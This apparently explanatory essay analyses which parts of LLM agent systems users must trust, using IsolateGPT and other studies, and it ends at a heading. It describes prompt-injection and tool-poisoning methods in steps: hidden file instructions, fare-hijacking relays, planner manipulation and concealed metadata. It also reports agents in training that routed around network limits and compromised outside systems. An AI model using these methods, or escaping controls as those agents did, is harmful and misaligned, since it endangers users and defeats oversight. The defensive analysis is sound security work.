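# The trusted computing base of LLM agent systems and the risk of a compromised hub

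## What a trusted computing base is and how an LLM agent is put together

The trusted computing base (TCB) of a computer system is the set of parts that must work correctly for a stated security property to hold. If the property is "only John receives the report", the TCB contains every piece of hardware, software and stored data that could cause the report to reach someone else if it went wrong. Security engineers have used the idea since the late 1970s, mostly for operating systems, to decide which parts of a machine need intensive scrutiny and which can fail without harm.

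An LLM agent is built around a large language model (LLM), a program that produces text in reply to text. Developers connect the model to tools such as a mailbox, a file store or a command line, so that it can carry out tasks a user describes in ordinary language. The agent also relies on conventional software, including a memory of earlier conversations, records of what the user has allowed, channels for messages, and an operating system. In many designs, a central coordinator, the hub, connects these parts and has access to every tool. The older theory of trusted computing bases helps to determine how much of such a system a user has to trust, and how far the damage spreads if an attacker takes over the hub.

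### From the Orange Book to a membership test

The standard definition of a trusted computing base comes from the US Department of Defense's *Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria* (1985), which set out how to rate commercial computers that would handle classified information. It is usually called the Orange Book. Marvin Schaefer's *If A1 is the Answer What was the Question* traces that name to the paper cover of the August 1983 version, which followed drafts in powder blue, white and olive green. The term is slightly older, since the book's references include *Specification of a Trusted Computing Base*, a 1979 report by G. H. Nibaldi of the MITRE Corporation, a US research contractor.

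The Orange Book's glossary defines a TCB as "the totality of protection mechanisms within a computer system", including hardware and firmware, that together enforce a security policy. *DoD Standard 5200.28*, a list of changes between the 1983 and 1985 editions, shows that the 1985 edition added a sentence allowing a TCB to consist of several components. According to the same glossary entry, correct enforcement depends only on the mechanisms inside the TCB and the settings that administrators enter, such as a user's clearance. A failure anywhere else should not break enforcement, and the Department of Defense required designers to build the TCB so that nobody has to trust the parts outside it.

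The boundary of the TCB depends on what the policy covers. On a general-purpose computer, the TCB includes key elements of the operating system, and sometimes all of it. The Orange Book adds that in an embedded system, the policy may concern objects that have meaning only to the application, and then the TCB includes application code as well. The same applies to LLM agents, because an operating system manages files, processes and network connections but has no representation of "the annual report" or of which John the user means.

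The word "trusted" misleads newcomers because in ordinary speech it is praise. Ross Anderson, in *What Is Security Engineering?*, the opening chapter of the textbook *Security Engineering*, follows the US National Security Agency (NSA) in defining a trusted component as one whose failure can break the security policy and a trustworthy component as one that won't fail. In Anderson's example, an NSA employee caught selling key material to a foreign diplomat in an airport toilet is trusted but not trustworthy. Calling a component trusted therefore means that security depends on it, whether or not that dependence is wise.

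Under Anderson's definition, a part belongs to the TCB for a given property if its failure alone can break that property. Failure here means any behaviour the part is capable of, from a crash to whatever an attacker would choose. This test is wider than the Orange Book's glossary entry, which counts only mechanisms with a protective job. The difference is large for agents because a language model isn't built as a protection mechanism, but its output often determines who receives a file.

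If two independent checks run in sequence and either would stop a bad request, the failure of one alone does not break the property, so under a strict reading of the test neither belongs to the trusted computing base. It is safer to count the pair as a single member, because checks that look independent often share a weakness.

The boundary of a TCB also depends on which security property it has to protect. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) sorts security violations into unauthorized release of information, unauthorized modification, and unauthorized denial of use, and the same machine can have a different TCB for each. Suppose a cloud drive keeps a second copy of the annual report on a backup server. The backup server is in the TCB for secrecy because it could leak its copy, but it is not in the TCB for availability, because the user can still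 open the original if the copy is lost. A router that carries only encrypted traffic to the drive is in the TCB for availability but not for secrecy, since it can cut the user off but cannot reveal the report. The 1985 revision of the Orange Book explicitly emphasizes preventing disclosure.

### The reference monitor and least privilege

The classic way to leave most of a system outside the TCB is to put the security decisions in a reference monitor, a mechanism that checks every security-relevant request against a policy and that nothing can bypass or alter. The idea reached the Orange Book from a 1972 study for the US Air Force by James P. Anderson (no connection with the textbook). The study required any implementation to be tamper-proof, always invoked, and small enough to analyse and test completely. "Always invoked" means both that the check runs on each request and that there is no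 other route to the resource. Many later lists count these as separate requirements.

The requirement that a TCB be small rests on an argument that Saltzer and Schroeder called "economy of mechanism". A flaw that opens an unwanted path to data does not show up in normal use, because ordinary users do not look for improper access. Finding it takes something like line-by-line inspection, which is practical only for a small and simple design. The Department of Defense applied this reasoning to systems whose makers had added security afterwards. The TCB of such a system spreads over much of the system, so evaluators can only test it, and because no test of something that complex is exhaustive, these products had to go into the lower rating classes. Present-day agents seem similar, since their permission prompts and filters were usually added after the product was released.

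The rule behind "always invoked" is complete mediation, which requires the system to check every access to every object for authority. Saltzer and Schroeder concluded from this rule that the system needs a foolproof way to identify the source of each request. They also concluded that designers should be suspicious of any scheme that saves time by remembering the result of an earlier check, because the authority may have changed since.

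A recent failure shows how easily a second route appears. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by researchers at Google, NVIDIA, several US universities and other organisations, describes agents that OpenAI was running in internal training and evaluation with some safeguards switched off. OpenAI had restricted the agents' direct network connections but had given them a shared service for downloading software packages, which could make outbound requests on their behalf. The agents used this service to get around the restriction and to pass messages between runs that OpenAI meant to keep apart. With no outside attacker directing them, they then compromised systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and gained administrator access to an OpenAI research cluster. The check on direct connections may have worked perfectly, but it did not cover requests made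 through the package service.

The companion rule is least privilege. Saltzer and Schroeder wrote that every program and every user should operate with the smallest set of privileges the job requires. This limits the damage from an accident or error. It also shortens investigations of misused privileges, because fewer programs could be responsible.

The rule is fairly easy to apply to an ordinary app. An Android app does a fixed set of things, so its developer can list the permissions in advance and the user can accept or refuse them at installation. An agent, however, has no fixed job. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* argues that an agent's proper privileges change with each request and must be derived from a natural-language description, which no one can yet reliably turn into a formal policy. In practice, many agents hold broad standing access instead. For example, sending one file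 to one person requires read access to that file and permission to send one message, but the assistant may have access to the whole drive and the whole mailbox.

### One request, part by part

Suppose a user types "email the annual report from my cloud drive to John" to an assistant with email and cloud drive tools. The user has already signed in to both services, so the assistant acts with the user's authority from the start.

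The coordinator first assembles an input for the language model from the request and the tool metadata. The metadata for each tool includes a name, a plain-language description, and a schema that lists the fields a call must contain and the form of the result. Many agents obtain this metadata through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a widely used standard for connecting agents to tools and data sources, which Anthropic introduced in 2024. A program that offers tools over MCP sends the agent a list of the tools and their descriptions, and the agent later sends calls that name a tool and fill in its fields. The coordinator also adds information from memory, which stores past interactions and facts extracted from them. In this example, the memory contains an address and the fact that "John" is the John in the finance department.

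The planner, which is the language model or the part of the coordinator that contains it, uses all this to decide which tools to call and in what order. Its first output is a structured call, still only text, asking the drive tool to find the annual report. The dispatcher, which is ordinary code, parses the text, matches it to a real function and starts the action. A lookup in the permission store, which holds settings, saved approvals and credentials, finds a login token for the drive and a record that the user has allowed reading. The message layer then carries the call to the drive tool, which may run in a separate process or on another company's server, and the tool fetches the file. Underneath, the operating system starts the local processes, keeps their memory separate and opens their network connections.

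The result returns by the same route, and the text of the report may now enter the planner's input. The planner then calls the email tool with John's address and the file attached. If the permission store holds no standing approval for sending, the assistant shows the user a confirmation box, and the email tool sends the message once the user approves.

An attacker can interfere with this sequence without breaking any code, by using prompt injection, which means placing text in the model's input that makes the model follow the attacker's instructions. The user's request, the tool descriptions and the contents of a fetched file all reach the model as one stream of tokens (the fragments of text it processes), and nothing in the stream reliably separates instructions from data. For example, someone who can edit the annual report could add a line in white type telling the assistant to copy the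 file to another address. The planner may then produce a well-formed email call, the dispatcher will execute it as designed, and every log entry will look normal. Older systems solved similar problems with hard barriers, such as processor settings that stop a machine from running data as code. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* reports that the existing barriers for language models are best-effort and that persistent attackers have consistently got past them. In one case it describes, a prompt hidden in a code file told Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to read secret keys from a settings file and then run `ping`, a network command that Anthropic had mistakenly allowed without human approval. The keys left the machine inside a routine address lookup.

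We can now apply the membership test to the assistant. Suppose the property is secrecy, meaning that only John may receive the report, and the user has told the assistant to stop asking before it sends email.

| Part | A failure that could by itself expose the report |
|---|---|
| User | Names the wrong person, or gives a hostile program access to the drive |
| Planner | Writes another address into the email call |
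| Tool metadata | Contains text that steers the planner into sending a second copy |
| Memory | Holds an attacker's address under John's name |
| Permission store | Releases the drive's login token to the wrong program |
| Message layer | Alters the address in transit, or delivers the file to the wrong process |
| Dispatcher | Runs a different call from the one the planner wrote |
| Tool | Sends a copy elsewhere while it has the file open |
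| Operating system | Lets another program read the file or the tool's memory |

Every row passes, so every part is in the TCB for this property. Restoring the confirmation box would in principle remove the planner from the TCB, because the user could then catch a wrong address, but only if they read the box each time.

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* defines a much smaller TCB, made up of the host operating system, the isolation mechanisms, the policy and the reference monitor. It excludes the model, and the security argument does not depend on how the model behaves. This is a design goal, and an agent meets it only if a monitor checks each action the model requests against a policy that already names the permitted recipient. The assistant in the example has no such monitor, so its planner remains inside the TCB. The paper also generally excludes tools, except for any components that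 enforcement relies on. That exclusion seems too broad for keeping this report secret, because the email tool has to open the file to attach it, and checking the planner's calls will not prevent the tool from keeping a copy.

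## The hub-and-spoke design and what it asks users to trust

The assistant in the example puts the descriptions of all its tools into one model's input, so even a tool the task doesn't use belongs to the TCB. A ride-sharing app's description, for instance, could include an instruction to copy every outgoing attachment to another address. One way to shrink the TCB is to give each tool its own model and let the tools exchange messages only through the hub. Wu, Roesner and colleagues built a working system with this design in *SECGPT* (2024), and renamed it IsolateGPT when they published it at the NDSS security conference in 2025. Each tool runs with its model in an isolated environment, which they call a spoke.

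### One context for every tool

IsolateGPT replaces the example assistant's shared context window. A context window is the text a model can take into account at once, and the example assistant puts tool descriptions, earlier conversation and tool results into one model's window. This makes it very easy to combine tools. To attach a file to an email, the model copies the drive tool's result into the email tool's call, and neither tool's developer has to know that the other tool exists.

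A shared context window leaves every tool open to prompt injection because instructions from every source in the window have the same privileges, as Wu, Roesner and colleagues (2025) explained in their conference talk on *IsolateGPT*.

Shared contexts can also cause harm without an attacker. Wu and colleagues built a conventional agent called VanillaGPT as a baseline and installed two harmless tools in it, one for medical appointments and one for flights. The flight tool's description included a vague request for any personal information the system already had. When the user booked a flight to Paris, VanillaGPT told the flight tool about the heart surgery and asthma the user had mentioned while making the medical appointment. In another test, a fiction-writing tool and a symptom checker both had forcefully worded descriptions, and a question about fatigue and pain produced an answer that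 was partly a story.

The shared context is still the normal design. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) examined four popular open-source agents, OpenClaw, IronClaw, Nanobot and NemoClaw, and found that all four put trusted and untrusted data into one model context. NemoClaw runs the whole agent inside a sandbox, a restricted environment with a limited view of the machine. This protects the computer but doesn't isolate the tools inside the sandbox from one another.

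### A request's route through the hub

IsolateGPT's hub consists of an operator, a planner and a memory. The operator is ordinary code that runs a fixed sequence of steps, the planner is a language model, and the memory stores what the user has exchanged with every tool. Each spoke has its own operator, model and memory. Wu and colleagues kept language models out of the operators because operators handle text from untrusted tools, and code that never interprets the text can't follow instructions hidden in it.

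1. The hub operator receives the request and passes it to the planner, together with context from memory and the descriptions of the available tools.
2. The planner picks email as the primary tool and the cloud drive as a secondary tool that may have to help, and it records that the email tool depends on data from the drive. If several email tools could do the job, the user chooses one.
3. The operator looks in the hub's memory for data the email tool will need, such as John's address, and asks the user for permission to share it.
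4. The operator starts a spoke for the email tool, or reuses one that is already running, and hands over the request and the approved data.
5. The spoke's own model makes a more detailed plan. It has a list of functions that the system supports in general, but no information about which tools this user has installed. The plan calls for a file that the email tool does not have.
6. The spoke operator sends the hub a request for that function. The hub operator compares the request with the planner's earlier plan and shows the user a permission dialog, which includes a warning if the plan did not foresee the request. After approval, it relays the message, in a fixed format, to the drive's spoke.
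7. The drive's spoke fetches the file with the help of its own model. The file travels back through the hub, again with the user's consent.
8. The email spoke prepares the message. Because sending is irreversible, the user has to confirm it, and the spoke's reply then goes to the hub operator, which displays it.

The planner finishes its plan before any spoke opens a file or email for this request. Hostile text in those files or emails therefore cannot influence the plan, which the operator later uses for comparison, but text that entered the hub's memory during earlier requests might. These checks interrupt the user, who could see as many as five dialogs for this one email if they approve every step separately. Saved approvals reduce that number, but irreversible actions always need a new approval.

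Some requests, such as price comparisons, involve several tools that do not need each other's data. The hub keeps these tools apart and starts an empty spoke, which has a model but no tool, to combine their answers.

### Two attacks on both designs

Wu and colleagues tested this last arrangement with two ride-sharing apps they wrote, Metro Hail and Quick Ride. The user wanted the cheaper ride. Quick Ride was malicious and contained an instruction to add $10 to whatever fare Metro Hail reported. The instruction worked in VanillaGPT because the same model read it and handled Metro Hail's answer. In IsolateGPT, the instruction reached only the model in Quick Ride's spoke, which had no access to Metro Hail's fare, and both fares came back unchanged.

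The protection is less complete than this result suggests. The empty spoke that compares the fares holds text from both apps in one context, so its safety depends on how well the hub and the user have screened the messages going into it. In *ACE*, Li, Mallick and colleagues (2025) later managed to inflate Metro Hail's fare by getting Quick Ride's output to a model in the hub. They describe the hub as a central point of failure.

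The other case study used existing Gmail and Google Drive connectors, with an attacker outside the system. The attacker sent the user an email containing instructions to find a sensitive document in the drive, email it out, and delete both emails to hide the theft. VanillaGPT followed all the instructions when the user asked about recent mail. In IsolateGPT, the model in the email spoke also tried to follow them, but it had no direct access to the drive. Its request had to go through the hub, whose plan for summarising an email contained no drive call, so the permission dialog included a warning. The user refused the request, and the attack failed.

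Wu and colleagues scripted that refusal. In their instructions for reproducing the results, they state that their evaluation assumes users reject requests that come with a warning, and they tell anyone repeating this test to deny permission. They also point out that even a user who had permanently allowed the two tools to work together would still have to confirm the outgoing email, which is a further safeguard.

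The design's stated scope does not cover attacks that use only one tool. If the hostile email had told the model to forward other messages from the same mailbox, the email spoke would have needed nothing from the drive, and only the confirmation before sending could have stopped the attack.

### What the 20.2% and the 7.6% measure

For a larger test, Wu and colleagues took 1,054 attacks from InjecAgent, a published collection of prompt injections against tool-using models, and added 544 of their own aimed at data in the system's memory. Both agents ran on GPT-4, which is far weaker than today's models, so the absolute rates are mainly of historical interest. In their talk, Wu and colleagues sorted the results into three groups.

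| Attack family | Number of attacks | Succeeded against VanillaGPT | Led to a permission dialog in IsolateGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Making a tool act against the user | 510 | 23.2% | 5.6% |
| Stealing data held by a tool | 544 | 34.4% | 15.2% |
| Stealing data held by the system | 544 | 3.2% | 2.0% |
| All | 1,598 | 20.2% | 7.6% |

The percentages in the bottom row, 20.2% and 7.6%, count different events, so they can't be compared directly as success rates. In VanillaGPT, about 320 attacks achieved their goal. In IsolateGPT, about 120 attacks got far enough to prompt the user, and their success depended on the user's answer. IsolateGPT's success rate therefore ranges from 0% if the user always refuses to at most 7.6% if the user always agrees. The talk gave IsolateGPT's success rates as ranges for this reason, for example from 0% to 15.2% for data held by a tool.

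Isolation does not explain all of the other 92.4% either. Nearly 80% of the attacks failed against VanillaGPT, which had no protection beyond GPT-4's own training. Wu and colleagues found that the model had often recognised the injection and ignored it. The clearest evidence for isolation comes from thefts that needed two tools, one to read the data and another to send it out. Once such an attack had worked on the first tool in VanillaGPT, it worked on the second 81.3% of the time. In IsolateGPT, the attack has to go through the hub to reach the second tool.

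The low rates for data held by the system are harder to interpret. Wu and colleagues attribute them mainly to the test prompts, which asked for data under the labels a tool would use, while the system's memory may store the same data under different labels. The evaluation is therefore least informative about the hub's own memory, which holds data from every tool.

All of the roughly 120 dialogs carried a warning, but the test included no harmless requests, so a hub that warned about everything would also have scored 100%. *Taxonomy, Evaluation and Exploitation of IPI-Centric LLM Agent Defense Frameworks* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports results for IsolateGPT on ordinary tasks, with no attack present, from AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office, travel, banking and chat work. IsolateGPT raised false alarms on 32.5% of the office tasks, 23.8% of the chat tasks, 15% of the travel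 tasks and 6.25% of the banking tasks. Users who get that many false warnings will have less reason to believe a true one.

### Speed, price and finished tasks

Wu and colleagues measured speed on 103 queries from a public test suite. IsolateGPT took less than 30% longer than VanillaGPT on 78 of them (75.73%). Easy cases raise that share, since 42 of the 103 queries used no tool, and their mean time rose only from 19.5 to 21.4 seconds. For queries that needed several tools, the mean more than doubled, from 30.3 to 65.3 seconds. With ten or more tools, it rose from 58.0 to 126.7 seconds.

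Most of the added time in the multi-tool queries went into planning and memory lookups inside the spokes, because each spoke's model has to work out its part of the task again. Wu and colleagues' timings include starting every spoke from scratch, which a system in daily use would not have to do, but they leave out the seconds a person needs to read a permission dialog and decide, because the software granted all permissions automatically. On a sample of a tenth of the queries, IsolateGPT cost 1.85 times as much to run.

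In these tests IsolateGPT gave the right final answer as often as VanillaGPT in every category that used tools, but the tasks were simple. In the multi-tool category, the agent had to spell out a given string using 26 apps that each typed one letter of the alphabet. When Ji and colleagues used the harder tasks in AgentDojo and the newer GPT-4o model, IsolateGPT completed 37.11% of the tasks, compared with 80.41% for an undefended agent. *AgentSys* (2026), which proposes a competing defence, also reports that IsolateGPT lost more than half of the undefended agent's performance, and attributes this to IsolateGPT's rigid execution paths.

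Ji and colleagues turned off the steps that need a person, so a user who could overrule false alarms might recover some of the lost tasks. Still, the early finding that isolation does not reduce functionality seems to hold only for simple tasks.

The same re-test supports the security claim. Injections succeeded 0.12% of the time on average against IsolateGPT, compared with 23.69% against the undefended agent, and this time no human was there to refuse anything. However, Ji and colleagues assumed that the agent's memory, its tool descriptions and the operating system were trustworthy, and attacked only through the results that tools return.

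### Where the trust goes

Wu and colleagues make similar assumptions, some openly and some in passing. They state at the outset that the language model and the machine hosting it are trustworthy and uncompromised. They must mean the model as its provider supplies it, because the design allows for a spoke's model that reads a hostile email and may well then do what the attacker wants. The design makes no such allowance for the hub's planner, because the system has no second plan to compare with the planner's.

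Wu and colleagues' argument that the hub's warnings are reliable also depends on the tool descriptions and the data in the hub's memory being sound. They describe both as "vetted". The warnings come from comparing a request with the plan, and the plan is sound only if the descriptions and data are.

Reviewers vet a tool's description before the tool enters an app store, and the same review can determine which of the tool's actions count as irreversible. The reviewers are therefore part of the TCB, although the architecture does not include them. But the 2024 threat model allows an attacker to trick users into installing a malicious app from outside the store, and no store review would have covered that app's description. The hub builds its memory from a log of the user's conversations with every tool, so the memory can contain text from untrusted tools.

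The last assumption concerns the user, who has to read the dialogs and refuse when a warning appears.

Applying the membership test to both designs shows what isolation gains and where it puts the burden. The property is still that only John receives the report, but the user now has no saved approvals and reads every dialog.

| Part | Shared-context agent | IsolateGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Installed tools that the task does not use | In the TCB, because their descriptions are in the model's input | Outside it, if review has kept hostile text out of their descriptions |
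| Email and drive tools | In the TCB | In the TCB, because both handle the file |
| Memory | In the TCB | In the TCB, because it supplies John's address |
| Coordinating code | In the TCB, because it carries out every call | In the TCB, because it also starts every spoke, relays every message and applies every permission |
| Reviewers of tools | Useful, but the design does not count on them | In the TCB, because the planner relies on their work |
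| User | In the TCB | In the TCB, and also the final check on messages between tools |

The first row shows the gain. If a user has installed 30 tools and a task needs two of them, 28 third-party developers drop out of the TCB for that task. This is a large improvement because those developers are the people the user knows least about.

The burden moves to the hub because controlled cooperation requires a component that can see all the tools. IsolateGPT deliberately limits what each spoke can see. A spoke cannot see which other tools are installed, and during an exchange it has only a temporary identifier for its partner. This prevents a malicious tool from looking for targets, but it also means that a benign drive tool cannot tell whether a request came from the email tool or whether the hub will deliver the file to the right place. The hub holds the history of all the spokes and the list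 of installed tools, and it produces the assessment that the user sees in each dialog. If the hub misroutes a file or leaves out a warning, the spokes will not detect the error.

Wu and colleagues compare the hub to the kernel of an operating system, the core program that controls access to the machine. The comparison fits the hub operator well because it is conventional code with a fixed flow, which an auditor could in principle check line by line, as the Orange Book tradition demands. But the planner is a language model, and there is no comparable way to inspect one, so the comparison fits it badly.

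## The planner and the tool descriptions it reads

An analysis of the hub's planner has to start from its input, because nobody can check a language model line by line. In most agents, that input consists of the user's request, entries from memory, tool metadata, and the output of tools that have already run. The user writes only the request. Tool developers write the metadata, and a tool's output may contain text from anyone who can reach the tool, such as the sender of an email or the editor of a shared file. Memory can hold text from any of these sources, including instructions that an attacker planted in an earlier session.

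The planner reads everything together before it decides on the next call, so everyone who wrote part of that text has some influence over which tools the hub calls, in what order, with what field values, and when the task ends. Designers can't simply forbid this influence. Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025) point out in *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* that a tool's documentation has to change the model's behaviour, because the model learns from it how to use the tool. Tool output can also change a task for good reasons. If a user asks for a summary of an issue in a software project, the agent may read there that the issue depends on another one, and sensibly summarise both. Christodorescu and colleagues distinguish this from prompt injection by where the new instruction came from and how far it changes the task.

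They compare the situation to programs that load extra code while running, as a browser does with almost every web page. A browser knows the address each script came from, can verify that a third-party script is unchanged since the site's developer approved it, and limits what each script can access. Agents have no reliable way to trace an instruction to its source or to limit its effects.

### Attacks through a tool's output

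As Wu and colleagues describe IsolateGPT, tool output does not reach any model in the hub. The hub operator, which handles every message from a spoke, is ordinary code with no language model in it. Li and colleagues, who attacked the publicly released code, describe a hub in which a model does read tool output. In their account, the planner drafts a detailed plan, but the system keeps only the list of tools it mentions. The execution manager, which has its own language model, then picks a tool from the list and sends it the data it needs. The manager's model receives the raw result in one prompt with the user's request and the earlier context, decides on the next step, and repeats this until it judges the task complete.

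The two accounts may partly describe the same thing, if Li and colleagues count the model in the empty spoke, which combines the answers of independent tools, as part of the hub. Alternatively, the released code may differ from the published design. Either way, some model reads text from every tool involved before the user gets an answer. That model has more authority in the execution manager, which chooses the next tool itself, than in an empty spoke, which must request each exchange from the hub operator. A hostile output can't make the manager call a tool that the planner left off the list, but it can affect the order of the calls, the data each tool receives and when the task stops.

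Li and colleagues reused the scenario of the two ride-sharing apps, the honest Metro Hail and the malicious Quick Ride. The user asks for the fare from Main Street to Elm Avenue.

In the attack called Execution Flow Disruption, the plan lists Quick Ride first and Metro Hail second. The execution manager calls Quick Ride with the two street names, but instead of a fare it gets a warning that criminals are using all fare-calculating tools to distribute drugs. The manager's model treats the warning as true and abandons the task without calling Metro Hail. The user sees an apology for a technical error with the tools, which doesn't identify the app that caused the problem. (One sentence in the paper names Metro Hail as the altered app, but the order of events only makes sense if it was Quick Ride, and the accompanying diagram also shows Quick Ride as the altered app.) A well-designed hub would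 have shown Metro Hail's fare and reported that Quick Ride had failed.

The second attack, Execution Manager Hijack, changes the answer:

1. The manager calls Metro Hail and receives the correct fare.
2. It calls Quick Ride, which returns a block of instructions and a request to repeat them word for word.
3. The model in Quick Ride's spoke does as the text asks, so the instructions become the spoke's reply.
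4. The reply enters the context of the manager's model, next to Metro Hail's fare.
5. The manager follows the instructions. It reports a normal fare for Quick Ride and an inflated one for Metro Hail.

In its developers' test, IsolateGPT had stopped a similar attempt to inflate Metro Hail's fare. The new attack adds a request to repeat the text. Isolation stops a spoke's model from acting on another tool's data, but the model can still pass hostile text to a component that has that data.

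This result falls within the scope of Wu and colleagues' threat model, which gives ride-sharing apps that manipulate each other's fares as an example of what the design should prevent. They did plan for users to screen the messages between spokes, and a careful user might have noticed a fare report full of instructions. Li and colleagues present each attack as a worked example and don't measure how often it succeeds, so their results show that the attacks are possible but not how reliable they are. The damage was limited to a missing answer and a false one, and no data left the system.

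### An attack through a description

Planner Manipulation works before any tool has run. The descriptions of Quick Ride and Metro Hail both present the app as a fare calculator, but Quick Ride's also contains a command to leave Metro Hail out of the plan for any fare request. The planner reads the user's request and both descriptions, follows the command and includes only Quick Ride in the plan. The user gets one fare and no sign that the hub skipped Metro Hail.

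IsolateGPT's warnings don't help here, because every later step follows the plan exactly. Letting the user choose between tools that could do the same job doesn't help either, because the planner supplies the list of candidates.

Li and colleagues call an attacker weak if tool descriptions and schemas remain trustworthy, and strong if the attacker can write those too. They judge that IsolateGPT's planning withstands only the weak attacker, while its execution can fail against both. Another defence, f-Secure, has the same gap in its planning because it lets its planner read only trusted inputs but counts tool descriptions among them. Li and colleagues' own design, ACE, avoids the problem by having a planner settle the main steps before any model reads a description.

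### What a reviewer of descriptions would have to catch

The planner reads every tool description, so tool metadata is in the TCB. An attack that exploits this is called tool poisoning. According to *Weighing the Envelope* (2026), the security company Invariant Labs introduced the term and applied it to hidden instructions, rug pulls and tool shadowing. A hidden instruction is text in the description meant for the model and not for the user. In a rug pull, the developer gets a harmless description approved and then changes it. In tool shadowing, one tool's description tells the model how to use a different tool.

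IsolateGPT relies on app-store reviewers to keep such text out, but reviewers may not see what the model sees. *MCPThreatHive* (2026) lists descriptions that contain zero-width characters, which are invisible on a screen, and letters that look like other letters. It also notes that an attacker can leave the main description clean and put the instruction into the schema, where each input field has its own short explanation. The model reads these explanations when it fills in a call, so they are a good place for an instruction that changes an address or a file name. *Unicode TAG-Block Concealment of Tool-Metadata Payloads in the Model Context Protocol* (2026) deals with a similar mismatch between the description a person approves and the one the model receives. Other payloads need no concealment because nothing in them looks malicious when read alone. The same paper notes that these survive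 a casual review.

Even a perfect review doesn't protect against a rug pull if the hub keeps relying on the old approval. Saltzer and Schroeder's suspicion of remembered checks applies directly, since the description has changed since the reviewer checked it. A hub could store a digital fingerprint of each approved description and block the tool when the description no longer matches, much as browsers do with third-party scripts. This would catch later changes but not a description that was hostile from the start.

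Shadowing is harder to review because it depends on what else the user has installed. A sentence in one tool's description about routing outgoing mail through a secure relay can cause the agent to send the annual report to a stranger, but only if the agent also has an email tool. A reviewer who examines one tool at a time would have to guess which tools users will combine.

### How often poisoned descriptions work

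Wang, Gao and colleagues (2025) ran the first large test of tool poisoning in *MCPTox*. They collected 353 real tools from 45 public MCP servers, used language models to write poisoned descriptions for them, and checked the descriptions by hand. The benchmark has 1,348 test cases, although the paper's counts for the separate attack types add up to 1,497. In each test, the agent's system prompt contained a server's real tools and one poisoned tool, and a user made a harmless request. An attack counted as successful only if the agent called a legitimate tool to do the damage, and the poisoned tool itself did not have to run.

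| Type of attack | Example | Average success |
|---|---|---|
| Hijack with an explicit trigger | The user asks for the time, and the description of a clock tool tells the agent to read a private login key first | 36.7% |
| Hijack with an implicit trigger | The user creates a file, and the description of a "security check" tool demands that the agent read the key before any file operation | 26.7% |
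| Parameter tampering | The user emails John, and another tool's description tells the agent to replace the recipient's address | 46.7% |

Parameter tampering is the failure that matters for the annual report. It was also the most successful type of attack. Wang and colleagues suggest this is because the agent still makes the call the user wanted, with only one value changed.

Averaged over 20 model settings, 36.5% of attacks succeeded. OpenAI's o1-mini was the most vulnerable at 72.8%, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet was at 34.3%. Alibaba's open model Qwen3-14b, with its reasoning mode switched off, had the lowest rate at 5.1%. Models rarely refused, and even Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which refused most often, did so in under 3% of cases. Most attacks that failed did so because the model ignored the instruction. In another 18.9% of failures, the agent called the poisoned tool itself. Wang and colleagues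 don't count these as successes because the call isn't stealthy, so the success rate understates how often a description changed the agent's behaviour.

Wang and colleagues also moved attacks from InjecAgent, the collection used to test IsolateGPT, out of tool outputs and into descriptions. Almost none worked. Against Qwen3-8b in reasoning mode, the success rate was 0.1%, compared with 41.8% for attacks written specifically for descriptions. They explain that text in an output is the last thing the model has read, so a bare command can be enough. A description is one of many in a long list, and a hostile one works best as a standing rule that states when to act, what to do and why this is supposedly necessary. Good results against hostile outputs may therefore be little evidence that a defence will stop hostile descriptions.

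Wang and colleagues concluded that more capable models are often more vulnerable because the attack exploits their skill at following instructions. Their evidence is good for reasoning but mixed for model size. Turning on reasoning raised the attack's success rate against Qwen3-32b from 23.7% to 58.5%, and the other three Qwen3 models showed the same pattern. But with reasoning on, the 14-billion-parameter model was less vulnerable than the 8-billion-parameter model, and the largest model was less vulnerable than Qwen3-32b. Some weak models may also have scored well only because they couldn't carry out the attacker's instructions.

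MCPTox records the call that a model produces, with no confirmation box or policy check that might stop it, so its rates describe planners and not complete systems. All the models it tested date from 2025 or earlier, but *Weighing the Envelope* still cited it in November 2026 for the finding that mainstream agents generally fail against poisoned descriptions. AI developers now publish rates for prompt injection, but these cover hostile content in general and don't report tool descriptions separately.

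### Current rates for prompt injection

Injection rates have fallen sharply during 2026, at least in developers' own tests. The figures below for Claude Opus 4.6 come from Anthropic's February system card (a developer's safety report on a model), as reported by VentureBeat. The figure for GPT-5.6 Sol comes from TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*, and the one for GPT-6 Astra comes from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which gives it as a 99.79% resistance rate.

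| Model | Test | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Restricted coding environment, no added safeguards | 0% over 200 attempts |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface with extended thinking, no added safeguards | 17.8% on a single attempt, 78.6% by the 200th |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | The same interface, with safeguards | 57.1% by the 200th attempt |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (August 2026) | OpenAI's automated test of indirect injection | 3.77% |
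| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | OpenAI's automated test of indirect injection | 0.21% |

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 likewise calls Mythos 5.1 the company's most robust model so far on an external benchmark of indirect injection. The older rates, including MCPTox's average of 36.5%, no longer describe the best models. But they can't be combined with the 2026 figures to show a trend, because each test used different attacks.

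Opus 4.6 stopped every attack in one environment but failed against more than a sixth of single attempts in another, which shows how much a rate depends on the setting. TechRepublic similarly notes that OpenAI's percentages count successful attempts in a test and don't give the probability of a breach in real use. OpenAI used its automated attacker, GPT-Red, both to train GPT-6 Astra and to test it, so an attacker who works differently might succeed more than 0.21% of the time.

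Attackers can also try more than once. If each attempt independently had a 0.21% chance of success, an attacker with 100 attempts would succeed about 19% of the time. That estimate is probably too high for simple repetition. Opus 4.6 had a 17.8% attack success rate per attempt, so if attempts were independent, success would have been almost certain after 30. The measured rate after 200 was 78.6%, so some scenarios must resist much better than others. Still, an agent that reads all of a user's mail gives strangers many attempts.

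### Whether the model is in the trusted computing base

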